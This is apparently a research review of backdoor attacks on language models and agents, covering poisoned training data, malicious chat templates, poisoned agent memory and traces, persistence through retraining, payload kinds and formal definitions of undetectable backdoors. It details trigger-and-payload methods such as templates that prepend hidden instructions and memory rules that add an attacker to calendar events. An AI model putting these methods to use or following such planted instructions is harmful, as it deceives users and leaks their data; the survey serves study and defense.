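*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni et al., 2025) sorts attacks into three phases. In pre-training, the attacker poisons the training text or alters the model before anyone adapts it. In fine-tuning, the attacker poisons the smaller dataset that a developer uses to adapt the model. At inference, the attacker can't change the model or its training data, so they manipulate the input instead.

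Zhou and colleagues' pre-training phase includes some attacks that don't tamper with the pre-training text. BadEdit edits the weights of a finished model without retraining it, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack targets the code that computes the loss. The inference phase is harder to reconcile with the usual definition of a backdoor, because its attacks don't change the model. BadChain, for example, works through the step-by-step reasoning in a prompt.

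*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, published in June 2026, covers all kinds of attack, not only backdoors, and uses eight stages. The last column of the table, which shows where each change ends up, is not part of the survey.

| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Where the change ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web pages, code and documents that developers gather | Weights |
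| Pre-training | The training process | Weights |
| Post-training | Example answers and preference data | Weights |
| Packaging and supply chain | Weights, adapters, tokenizers, loading code, prompt templates | Weights or other parts of the download |
| Retrieval and memory | Documents the model looks up, notes it has stored | Prompt |
| Prompting and inference | Text from the user or an outside source | Prompt |
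| Tools and agents | Tool descriptions and results | Prompt |
| Deployment and maintenance | Updates and settings | Depends on what the attacker replaces |

The survey treats each stage as a security boundary as well as a point in time. Someone has to decide at each boundary whether to trust outside material, and a check at one boundary does little to protect the next. For example, a digital signature on a model file can show that nobody changed the file after its publisher signed it, but it provides no information about the text the publisher trained on. The survey also warns that "poisoning" is too vague a term by itself, because an attacker could poison training text, preference data, a document collection or an agent's memory, and each requires a different defense.

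### What the attacker can alter

Pre-training text comes from sources that almost anyone can add to, such as websites and code repositories. The volume of text can dilute a trigger, but it also means people can't read it all. The trigger may be a word, a sentence structure, a topic or a code comment. Developers also train on text written by other models, and if they don't record where it came from, poisoned text can end up in a later model's training data.

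Instruction data consists of requests paired with good answers. In Virtual Prompt Injection, the attacker poisons a small number of these pairs. When the trigger appears, the trained model answers as if the user had added a sentence chosen by the attacker. Zhou and colleagues also describe an attack with a two-part trigger, with one part in the instruction and the other in the text that accompanies it. The backdoor activates only if both parts are present, so users are less likely to set it off by accident.

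Preference data records which of two answers people liked better. Developers usually train a separate reward model on these comparisons, then use its scores to adjust the language model. An attacker who corrupts the comparisons can therefore change the language model through the scores. Zhou and colleagues consider this harder than poisoning ordinary fine-tuning, since the language model does not learn directly from labeled answers.

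Many developers now fine-tune a model by training an adapter and leaving the original weights frozen. In one attack, the attacker trains a malicious adapter separately, then merges it with a harmless one without further training. Comparing the original weights with a trusted copy would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in the adapter.

A downloaded model also includes files other than weights. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can change how the model processes a dangerous string. A model repository can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. The download may also include a prompt template, where an attacker can put a triggered behavior.

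### Chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show who wrote each message. A small program called a chat template builds this sequence from the separate messages every time someone uses the model. GGUF, a popular file format for quantized models, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that changing this program is enough to create a triggered behavior. Their attacker downloads a published model, edits the template and uploads the file again. Let T be the original template, m the conversation and π a hidden instruction. The new template is

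T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger; T(m) otherwise.

The hidden instruction comes first in the prompt, the position that models learn to treat as most authoritative. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. Without the trigger, the original and modified templates produce the same prompt, so no test on ordinary prompts can distinguish them.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. They tested the original and modified templates, each with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions per condition.

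With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. Adding only the trigger or only the modified template changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both, average accuracy fell to 14.8%, ranging from 0.2% for the largest Llama model to 67.6% for a small Qwen model. Models that were better at following instructions tended to be easier to attack, although the study does not establish that one causes the other.

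In a second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never did so in the other three conditions. The researchers also repeated their tests on three models, using four programs to run the models, and the success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average.

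The same method worked on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the triggered attack succeeded 61% of the time with one model, 69% with another and 19% with a third. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. A defense that marks outside content as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction comes from the template instead.

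The security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, did not flag the modified files. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models, replied that users are responsible for checking what they download.

### A backdoor in the model or in the package?

Fogel and colleagues describe the downloaded file as a pair (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T is the template. The attack changes only the template, producing (θ, T′). If "model" means the weights, the model has no backdoor, and anyone who loads the same weights with the original template gets normal behavior. If "model" means the whole file, the model has a backdoor by the usual definition, because it has a trigger, a payload and otherwise normal behavior.

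Describing the backdoor as part of the package is more useful to a defender, because scanning the weights cannot find it and retraining them leaves the malicious template in place. Replacing the template, a single text field, removes the backdoor completely. Defenders can also read the trigger in the template's code, whereas they would have to reconstruct a trigger stored in weights. However, an attacker can make the trigger harder to read by encoding it.

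The obvious way to check a template is to compare it with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this but warn that it would raise many false alarms, because companies often customize their templates for legitimate reasons. Somebody still has to read the added lines, but the workload may be manageable, since the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 different templates.

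The chat-template attack leaves the model's weights clean, as the malicious compiler ImpNet does. ImpNet replaces the model's output with the attacker's, whereas the template only adds an instruction, which the unmodified model then follows. The template attack is therefore delivered like a supply-chain backdoor but changes the model's output the way a prompt injection does.

### Query, observation and thought attacks

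An agent works in a loop. The language model writes down a thought, takes an action such as searching a shop, and receives an observation such as a list of results. It then repeats these steps until the task is finished. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, describe step i of the loop as

taᵢ ~ π_θ(taᵢ | q, ta₍<ᵢ₎, o₍<ᵢ₎), with oᵢ = O(taᵢ).

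Here q is the user's request, taᵢ is the thought and action at step i, oᵢ is the observation that follows, and O is the environment that returns it. The model π_θ generates each thought and action from the request and all previous thoughts, actions and observations. An agent therefore has many inputs and outputs to attack, while an ordinary language model has one of each.

Yang and colleagues use this loop to define three attacks. In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request. For example, when a customer asks for sneakers, the agent searches only for Adidas. In an observation attack, the trigger is in what the environment returns. The agent searches normally, but if Adidas shoes appear in the results, it picks them without comparing the alternatives. In a thought attack, the final answer stays correct and only the intermediate steps change. For example, the agent always uses one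 translation tool, which the attacker might control, and still returns a good translation.

Query and observation attacks differ in where the trigger appears, while a thought attack is defined by what the backdoor changes. An attack could therefore be both an observation attack and a thought attack. For example, a phrase in a web page could make the agent switch to a different tool without affecting the final answer. Recording the trigger's location and the affected step separately would avoid this overlap.

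The NIST glossary describes rare triggers, but Yang and colleagues expect attackers of agents to choose common phrases, such as a request to buy sneakers, because the attacker profits when ordinary users activate the backdoor. Fogel and colleagues chose their triggers for the same reason. In one demonstration, the words on a checkout form activated the template.

Where the payload appears affects how a defender can look for it. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) have the agent check whether each action matches the thought before it. The agent then tries to reconstruct the user's request from its thoughts and compares the result with the real request. A backdoor that changes only the actions should fail the first check, and one that also changes the thoughts should fail the second. On database tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, these checks reduced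 one attack's success rate to 4%, while it stayed above 90% under the other defenses. A thought attack that only selects the attacker's translation tool might pass both checks, because using a translation tool is consistent with a request for a translation.

### Planning, memory and tools

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's work differently, into planning, memory and tool use. At each step the agent makes a plan, retrieves text from a memory or document store, and calls a tool. It adds all three results to its context and reads them again at the next step. Each attack in the paper tampers with only one of the three stages.

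Seven published attacks were tested on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or drive. Two of the attacks target planning, three target memory and two target tools. In some of the memory attacks, the attacker only adds documents to the store the agent consults. The framework classifies these as backdoors, even though the model's weights don't change.

Feng and colleagues use "persistence" to mean that a trigger introduced at one stage continues to affect later steps. With GPT models, they report that the trigger persisted in 43.58% of attacks on planning, 77.97% on memory and 60.28% on tools. However, they did not measure persistence separately. The same figures appear in their results as average attack success rates, and an attack can succeed without the trigger surviving many steps.

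The averages combine results for two GPT models on questions, code and driving. They leave out the website tasks, on which the one GPT model tested resisted nearly every attack. Including those results would lower the figures to about 37%, 68% and 52%. The planning figure comes from a single attack, BadChain, because the researchers tested the other planning attack only on open models. The two tool attacks had average success rates of 88% and 33%. The weaker one succeeded about 4% of the time on code but 62% and 83% of the time on driving.

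So the three percentages do not show how vulnerable each stage is in general. The finding that memory attacks work well has better support, since they had the highest average in four of the five model families. Feng and colleagues suggest these attacks work well because the agent keeps reading the poisoned text back into its context.

The study also found that an agent can follow an attacker's instructions and still do its job almost as well as usual. In one coding test, a memory attack succeeded 98% of the time, while the agent's accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 59.0% without an attack. Tests that only check whether the agent finished its task would have missed the attack.

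### Three ways into an agent's training

Developers often train agents on traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did during a task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways an attacker can exploit this. The attacker can supply poisoned traces, publish a base model that already has a backdoor, or poison the environment in which the developer collects traces.

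To save money, developers let a strong "teacher" agent explore websites or tools and then train a cheaper "student" on its traces. In environment poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher follows them, its traces record the harmful action, and the student learns to repeat that action when it encounters the same text. The attacker never has access to the dataset, the training process or the weights.

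The researchers tested the attacks on customer-service and website tasks. For the results in the table, the payload was to send private information to the attacker's server. The percentages in the last two columns are attack success rates, except those in parentheses, which show the share of poisoned data.

| Entry point | What the attacker provides | Customer-service tasks | Website tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
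| Poisoned traces | Part of the fine-tuning data | 97.1% with 100 traces (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 examples (1%) |
| Backdoored base model | A model trained on heavily poisoned traces | Above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
| Poisoned environment | A tool or web page that misleads the teacher | 100% with 200 traces (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 examples (2.3%) |

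The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned traces. On customer-service tasks, 40 traces had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. Larger models also proved more vulnerable. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and almost every time on larger ones.

The researchers also tried to filter the data from the poisoned environments with four models designed to detect harmful content. On the customer-service data, the most sensitive one caught 20.8% of the poisoned traces and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones. It would have left 158 poisoned traces in the dataset, more than the 100 that had been enough for the direct attack.

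Environment poisoning spans several stages. The attacker changes a tool or web page, the poison then enters the training data, and the backdoor ends up in the student's weights. A scheme that classifies attacks only by where the attacker acts would group it with malicious tool outputs, even though those affect only one session. For the student model's developer, it is a form of data poisoning.

### Does further training remove an inherited backdoor?

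Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors in base models survived clean fine-tuning almost intact. In an October 2026 study of coding agents, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues found that backdoors weakened much more. They backdoored three models so that a particular comment in code made the agent send out a file of passwords. The attack initially succeeded every time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean tasks and trained them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for good solutions.

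| Model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning hardly affected the rest. Similarly, when Boisvert and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model trained on poisoned traces, the model solved more tasks, but the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time. Rewarding a model for finishing a task doesn't discourage harmful actions that don't interfere with the task.

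The two studies used different tasks, triggers, models and amounts of poison, so comparing them does not show why one found so much more erosion. According to Zhan and colleagues, it helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning if it is strong at the start and if the weight changes that improve ordinary tasks during clean training do little damage to it.

An attacker can strengthen both before releasing the model. When Zhan and colleagues did so with the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack still succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The attacker did not need the developer's training data. How the attacker prepares a backdoor therefore partly determines whether clean training removes it.

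### Where prompt injection ends

In a prompt injection, the attacker gets a model to treat the attacker's text as instructions. The injection is indirect if the text is in something the model reads during its task, such as a web page or an email. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) says that backdoor attacks on agents are "also referred to as indirect prompt injection attacks".

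Their own experiment shows why the two are easy to confuse. The attacker hides instructions to install malware in a document and adds it to the collection that an agent consults. When a user's question makes the agent retrieve the document, 15 of the 18 models tested carry out the instructions. Much like a backdoored agent, the agent works normally most of the time but does harm under certain conditions.

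A backdoor differs most clearly from a prompt injection in that training created the link between its trigger and its payload. In the observation attack by Yang and colleagues, the trigger is the word "Adidas" in a list of search results. The word contains no instruction, and an untampered model would not be expected to react to it as the backdoored agent does. A prompt injection works on untampered models because they follow the instruction in its text. A defender who has clean weights can test for a backdoor by giving the clean model and the suspect model the same input and comparing their behavior.

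Boisvert and colleagues ran this test on environment poisoning, in which the trigger is a prompt injection. Before training on the poisoned traces, the student followed the hidden instructions in 17% of the customer-service tasks and 41% of the website tasks. After training, the rates were 100% and 91.7%. The attack is therefore partly ordinary prompt injection, especially on websites, but training made the student much more likely to follow the hidden instructions.

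Persistence is a less reliable criterion. An injected instruction usually stops having an effect when the session ends, while a backdoor in the weights remains. But agents now keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can get an instruction into them. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) hid instructions in documents and images for the agent to remember a rule of the form "when doing A, also do B". One such rule made the agent add the attacker as a guest to every new calendar event.

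The tests covered two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of attempts and OpenClaw in 73.7%. In tests of later sessions, the stored rule caused a leak 81.7% of the time in Claude Code and 55.5% in OpenClaw. The rule has a trigger and a payload and persists across sessions, but nobody has trained the model to follow it, and deleting the note removes the rule.

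Authors put such cases in different categories. Huang and colleagues say that backdoor attacks can link triggers to poisoned "memory, or other persistent components", a description that would include their own attack. The lifecycle survey treats malicious instructions in stored memory as a form of prompt injection.

Prompt injections and backdoors also tend to differ in who controls the trigger. In a prompt injection, the attacker has to get the instruction into the model's input. With a backdoor, an ordinary user may activate the payload without knowing it, as in the sneaker example. This distinction doesn't always hold, because the attacker in the study by Zhan and colleagues can place the trigger in a code repository, and in the calendar attack the user activates the stored rule.

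| Attack | Did training create the link? | How long does it last? | Who supplies the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary indirect prompt injection | No | Usually one session | The attacker |
| Poisoned document collection | No | Until someone removes the document | A user whose question retrieves it |
| Poisoned memory | No | Until someone deletes the note | A user doing a routine task |
| Malicious chat template | No | Until someone replaces the template | Usually the user |
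| Query attack | Yes | As long as the weights keep the link | The user |
| Observation attack | Yes | As long as the weights keep the link | The environment |
| Environment poisoning | Yes, by strengthening an injection | As long as the weights keep the link | The attacker's page or tool |

If "backdoor" means hidden behavior in the weights, only the last three attacks qualify. A broader definition based on persistence would also include the poisoned documents, memory and template. It groups attacks that look alike to a user but need different repairs. When an agent misbehaves, running the same weights with a trusted template, an empty memory and a clean document collection can show whether the cause lies outside the weights. The test input must still include the suspected trigger, because a backdoor in the weights would otherwise stay hidden.

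## What does a backdoor make the model do?

A backdoor's payload is easy to recognize when it is a wrong label, but with language models and agents, it can be hard to tell whether the payload has appeared.

### Wrong labels

Let f be the backdoored model, x an input whose correct label is c(x), and T the operation that adds the trigger. The attacker has several options:

| Payload | Mapping | Invented traffic-sign example |
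|---|---|---|
| One target for all inputs | f(T(x)) = t | Every stickered sign becomes "speed limit" |
| One target, some classes only | f(T(x)) = t if c(x) is in the set S; c(x) otherwise | Only stickered stop signs become "speed limit" |
| Target depends on the source class | f(T(x)) = g(c(x)) | Stop becomes yield, yield becomes speed limit, and so on |
| Several triggers, one target | f(Tᵢ(x)) = t for every i | A yellow or a blue sticker gives "speed limit" |
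| Several triggers, several targets | f(Tᵢ(x)) = tᵢ | Yellow gives "speed limit", blue gives "yield" |
| Untargeted error | f(T(x)) ≠ c(x) | A stickered sign gets any wrong label |

Gao and colleagues call a backdoor class-agnostic if the trigger works on inputs of any class, and class-specific if the effect depends on the input's class. In 2020 they found that most attacks used class-agnostic backdoors and most defenses targeted them. A defender who searches for a pattern that sends every image to the same label can miss a trigger that works only on stop signs.

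An untargeted backdoor can look like a targeted one. Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained a network containing their architectural backdoor to recognize faces. The trigger made it label every face "Will Smith", although an attacker using this backdoor cannot choose the label.

Models that do more than label whole images can fail in other ways. Abbasi and colleagues describe backdoors that make an object detector overlook an object or report it in the wrong place. In reinforcement learning, where a model makes a series of decisions, the harmful action can come several steps after the trigger and continue after the trigger is gone. Gao and colleagues point out that a defender who notices the action may be unable to trace it to the trigger.

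### Text and actions

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested several payloads for language models. The triggered model might refuse a harmless request with a fixed sentence, answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, or write more negatively about a chosen topic. The researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-2-7B-Chat with five kinds of trigger. On average across the triggers, the first two behaviors each appeared 84% of the time, but the negative writing appeared only 33% of the time, ranging from 5% with one trigger to 65% with another.

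Other payloads cause harm later. Gao and colleagues describe a code-completion model that suggests an old, insecure encryption mode, which does no harm until a programmer accepts the suggestion. *BadJudge* (2025) covers models that developers use to grade other models' answers. Poisoning 10% of the training data, with a rare word as the trigger, raised the attack success rate by at least 77.5% on all three models tested.

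When the model controls tools, the payload can be an action. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained coding models to issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared in a tool's output. The program that connects the model to its tools then ran the command like any other. They distinguish payloads that end the user's task, such as deleting the project's files, from those that run alongside it, such as installing a hidden program while the agent finishes the job. A user would soon notice the first kind but may miss the second, because they still get the result they asked for.

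### When has the attack succeeded?

Researchers compute the attack success rate for a classifier by comparing two labels. For generated text, they first have to decide which outputs count as the payload, and reasonable choices can give very different rates.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teacher models to answer triggered prompts with one fixed refusal sentence. They then trained student models to match the teachers' output probabilities on ordinary questions, with no examples of the backdoor. To test whether the students had inherited the backdoor, they first used a standard rule that counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains that exact sentence, and the success rate was 0.0% for every student.

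They then asked another language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. By that rule, one student refused 85.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 4% of clean ones. The student had learned to refuse but used its own words. For the teachers, which repeated the sentence almost exactly, the two rules agreed to within one percentage point. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 98% of 50 sampled answers.

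Both rules are defensible. The backdoor reached the student if the payload is refusing to help, but not if it is that particular sentence. The judge's figure is the better measure of harm, because the wording makes little difference to a user who gets no answer. A developer who relied on exact matching would have wrongly concluded that distillation had removed the backdoor.

Backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests raise a similar problem. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any response other than a refusal as a successful attack. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) requires detailed harmful content, so the attack fails if the model promises to help but provides nothing. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025) reports such cases, in which models begin to comply and then refuse to continue.

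As with the traffic-sign stickers, a success rate also needs to be compared with that of a clean model. In experiments by Li, Huang and colleagues, backdoored versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 89% of triggered harmful requests, but the original model already answered 83% of them. For Llama-2-13B-Chat the figures were 90% and 16%, so the backdoor had a much larger effect there despite a nearly identical success rate.

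A payload with several parts can also succeed only in part. BadChain, which works through the reasoning examples in a prompt, makes a model add a false step to its solution to a math problem. Li, Huang and colleagues found the false step in 82.5% of the answers from the smallest Llama-2 model, but only 8.6% ended in the number the attacker wanted. For the largest Llama-3 model, the figures were 99.2% and 84.4%. A likely reason for the smaller model's larger gap is that it often made further mistakes after adding the false step.

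For code, researchers often search for a telltale pattern. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) detects one database weakness by looking for a query built by joining pieces of text with a plus sign. The same weakness written another way would not match, so the measured rate could be too low.

Studies of agents differ on how far a malicious action must get before the attack counts as a success. Syros and colleagues count a success when the model issues the command and the connecting program accepts it. Their highest success rate was 96.2%. Li, Liang and colleagues, who tested a defense for agents, count a success when the agent takes the malicious action and the defense misses it, whatever the final outcome. Their rate therefore depends on the defense as well as the backdoor, so it isn't directly comparable with the 96.2%.

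### Integrity and availability

Security specialists commonly sort attacks by what they damage. An attack on integrity makes a system produce wrong results or take wrong actions. An attack on availability makes the system slow, expensive or unusable, and an attack on confidentiality reveals private information. Most of the payloads above are attacks on integrity. The fixed refusal is closer to an attack on availability, and Li, Huang and colleagues call it a form of denial of service.

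Other availability backdoors waste time or electricity. A language model normally ends its answer by producing a special stop token. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a poisoned model that never produces this token once the trigger appears in its input, so its output continues indefinitely. The attack worked every time with less than 1% of the training data poisoned, and it still worked after later safety training.

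Some backdoors are less conspicuous because they leave the answer correct but make the model use more computation or energy. The backdoor in *BadReasoner* (2025) makes a model write out far more reasoning than it needs before answering. The one in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes ordinary networks use more energy. Many of the values inside a network are zero, and some chips save energy by skipping them. The trigger leaves fewer zeros, so the chip can skip less. A test that checks only whether answers are correct would miss both attacks, even if it included the trigger. To detect them, the tester would have to measure running time, output length or energy use.

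Older papers use "availability attack" in another sense. Gao and colleagues note that the term often means poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy on all inputs. That attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor.

### Confidentiality: stealing data

A server often processes several users' requests together in a batch to use its hardware more efficiently. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) shows that an attacker who can change a model's architecture can read the inputs and outputs of other users in the same batch, or control the answers they receive. The researchers also built a tool that checks whether information can pass between users in a batch, and found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that accidentally leak information this way because of how they quantize numbers while running.

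*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) describes a theft that works even if the victim trains on a computer with no outside connection. The attacker publishes a model along with the code needed to run it. When a company fine-tunes the model on private data, the malicious code makes the model memorize passwords and similar secrets. Once the company offers the model to the public, the attacker recovers the secrets by sending it particular queries.

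The researchers counted a success only if every character of the secret and its accompanying check code was correct. On three tasks, they recovered 98 to 100% of the secrets they had planted, while the model's score on its intended task fell by less than 3%. However, the attack has limited capacity. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text instead of 0.37%, the success rate on a 3-billion-parameter model dropped to 67%. Four code scanners flagged nothing, and two AI models missed the attack in all 30 of their reviews.

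This backdoor is installed through the code, but the finished weights contain the secrets, and the attacker's query works as a trigger. Replacing the code before fine-tuning would prevent the theft, but doing so afterwards should not help because the model has already memorized the secrets.

The other case involves differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. The software computes the true answer q(D) from a database D and publishes

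output = q(D) + random noise.

*GPM* (Sun and He, September 2025) shows how to replace the usual bell-shaped noise with noise that looks the same but falls into thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction. Someone who knows that direction can tell which of two candidate databases, differing in one person's record, the software used. They subtract each database's true answer from the published output and check which remainder lies closer to a layer.

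The attack only lets someone who already has two candidate databases identify the right one. The attacker did so almost every time when the layers were thin enough, but did little better than guessing in some settings with the thickest layers tested. Sun and He applied the method to the training updates of three image networks and achieved success rates of 93 to 100%. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test of the outputs can tell the two kinds of noise apart without the secret direction. Someone who can read the source code could still find the change.

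This backdoor is in software and doesn't need a neural network; some of the experiments only counted how many records fell into each category. The backdoor has no trigger in the usual sense, because the attacker uses the secret to read an output, not to change what the software does. The same layered noise can also produce a backdoor in a model. According to Sun and He, a 2022 attack used it to set a network's random starting values, so that changing an input along the secret direction reversed the network's decision.

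### Does the goal limit the route?

Several studies suggest that an attacker can change a backdoor's goal without changing the method. Syros and colleagues used the same training procedure for three payloads, which targeted confidentiality, integrity and availability respectively. In the chat-template attack, Fogel and colleagues only had to rewrite the hidden instruction to switch from giving false answers to stealing login details. Feng and colleagues used one method of inserting triggers and varied the harm with the agent's job, from a wrong purchase to a sudden stop while driving.

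Weight editing can serve several goals, though less reliably than training on poisoned data. *BackdoorLLM*'s summary of earlier attacks lists data poisoning as suitable for any task but weight editing only for classification, which probably reflects what researchers had tried. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* later used weight editing to stop models from refusing requests, and Li, Huang and colleagues themselves used it to change the tone of generated text. The tone change worked more than 90% of the time on two small models, but the trigger made almost no difference on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Tanveer's edits to Phi-2 worked with one payload and failed with another.

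Some limits on what a backdoor can do come from what the attacker knows or can access. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker who backdoors a pretrained model can't target a particular label in a later task without knowing that task's labels. Stealing data between users in a batch requires a path from one user's data to another's, which an ordinary architecture is not supposed to contain.

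Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that their data-stealing attack requires control of the code, because only code can find unknown secrets during training. As evidence, they report that an attack through pretrained weights recovered none of the secrets. But that attack relies on a secret following a familiar opening phrase, which suits ordinary sentences better than random passwords. Its failure shows that one weight-based method doesn't work for such secrets, but doesn't rule out others.

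## What counts as a backdoor under the formal definitions?

Informally, a backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker adds to a model and a trigger activates. This definition doesn't specify whether the trigger must be secret, how well the model must work when the trigger is absent, or what "hidden" means. Researchers must decide these points before they can prove that a defender can or cannot find a backdoor, and their definitions differ.

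### A set of inputs with chosen wrong labels

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, define a backdoor for classifiers without mentioning an attacker. Let f be the function that gives every input its correct label. A backdoor is a pair

b = (T, T_L),

where T is a set of inputs, called the trigger set, and T_L gives each of them a label that differs from the correct one. A model M contains the backdoor if

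Pr[M(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for inputs x outside T, and

Pr[M(x) ≠ T_L(x)] ≤ ε for inputs x in T.

The definition requires the model to make few mistakes on ordinary inputs and to reliably make the chosen mistakes on the trigger set. In the invented traffic-sign example, T contains stickered images of all signs except speed-limit signs, and T_L is always "speed limit". The model mislabels 5% of clean images, and the trigger fails on 2% of stickered ones, so the model meets the definition with ε = 0.05.

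The inputs in T do not have to share a pattern. Someone could pick 100 unrelated photographs, give each a wrong label and train a network to memorize those labels. The result counts as a backdoor whether that person trains a new model or alters an existing one.

Adi and colleagues wanted the definition for watermarking, which lets a model's owner prove that somebody copied it. The owner backdoors their own model and keeps the trigger set secret. If a suspected copy gives the same odd labels on the trigger set, it probably came from the owner's model. The scheme also uses a cryptographic commitment, which hides its contents from everyone else and prevents the owner from changing them later.

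A watermark is useless if a thief can easily remove it, so Adi and colleagues add two conditions for a "strong" backdoor. First, two randomly generated trigger sets must almost never overlap. Second, if a method can remove the backdoor in a certain time without knowledge of the trigger set, it must also be able to produce an accurate model in that time from any starting model. A thief who could remove the backdoor this way would therefore save no work by stealing the watermarked model.

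### A pair of algorithms and a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret method for slightly changing any application so that the model approves it, and sells this service to applicants.

Their definition covers classifiers with two possible answers, −1 and 1. A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first, Backdoor, trains a classifier h̃ and also returns a secret key, bk. The second, Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a triggered input x′:

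x′ = Activate(x; bk), with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The first condition limits the size of the change to γ, and the second requires the answer to flip. Both must hold for every input in a stated set S. Neither condition depends on the correct label, so if the model was wrong about x, activating the backdoor can make it right.

The trigger can also differ for every input. In one construction, Goldwasser and colleagues add a small circuit to an existing classifier. The circuit divides the input's values into n groups, and a secret list specifies whether each group must contain an odd or even number of non-negative values. If every group matches the list, the circuit overrides the classifier. A random input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who knows the list can make any input match by changing the sign of at most n values.

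Anyone who reads this network can also read the list and use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checks with a digital signature. The circuit treats part of the input as a message and part as its signature. It contains a public key that can check signatures but not create them, so outsiders cannot make new triggered inputs even after seeing many examples. The researchers call this property non-replicability.

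The same circuit has legitimate uses. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) used signature circuits to attack image classifiers, and also to watermark them, trace leaked copies and authenticate users. In the authentication version, a user without a valid key gets the circuit's output instead of the classifier's. The key restores normal behavior, which reverses the two conditions set by Adi and colleagues.

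### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability relative to an honest training algorithm, Train. Let A be a test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time,

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| is negligible,

where h comes from Train and h̃ from Backdoor. "Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. A test may still flag half of all backdoored models, but then it must flag almost exactly half of the honest ones too.

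The definition has a black-box version, in which the detector can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which the detector can also inspect the model's weights. Both terms here describe the detector's access, not the attacker's.

The signature backdoor is black-box undetectable because finding an input on which the original and backdoored models differ would require forging a signature. But it is not white-box undetectable, since anyone who examines the network can find the circuit that verifies signatures.

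For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler kind of network, whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the first-layer weights from the layered noise that Sun and He later used against differential privacy, and keeps the noise's secret direction as the key. The attacker otherwise follows the honest procedure on the customer's data. Telling these weights from honest ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which concern grids of points and which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

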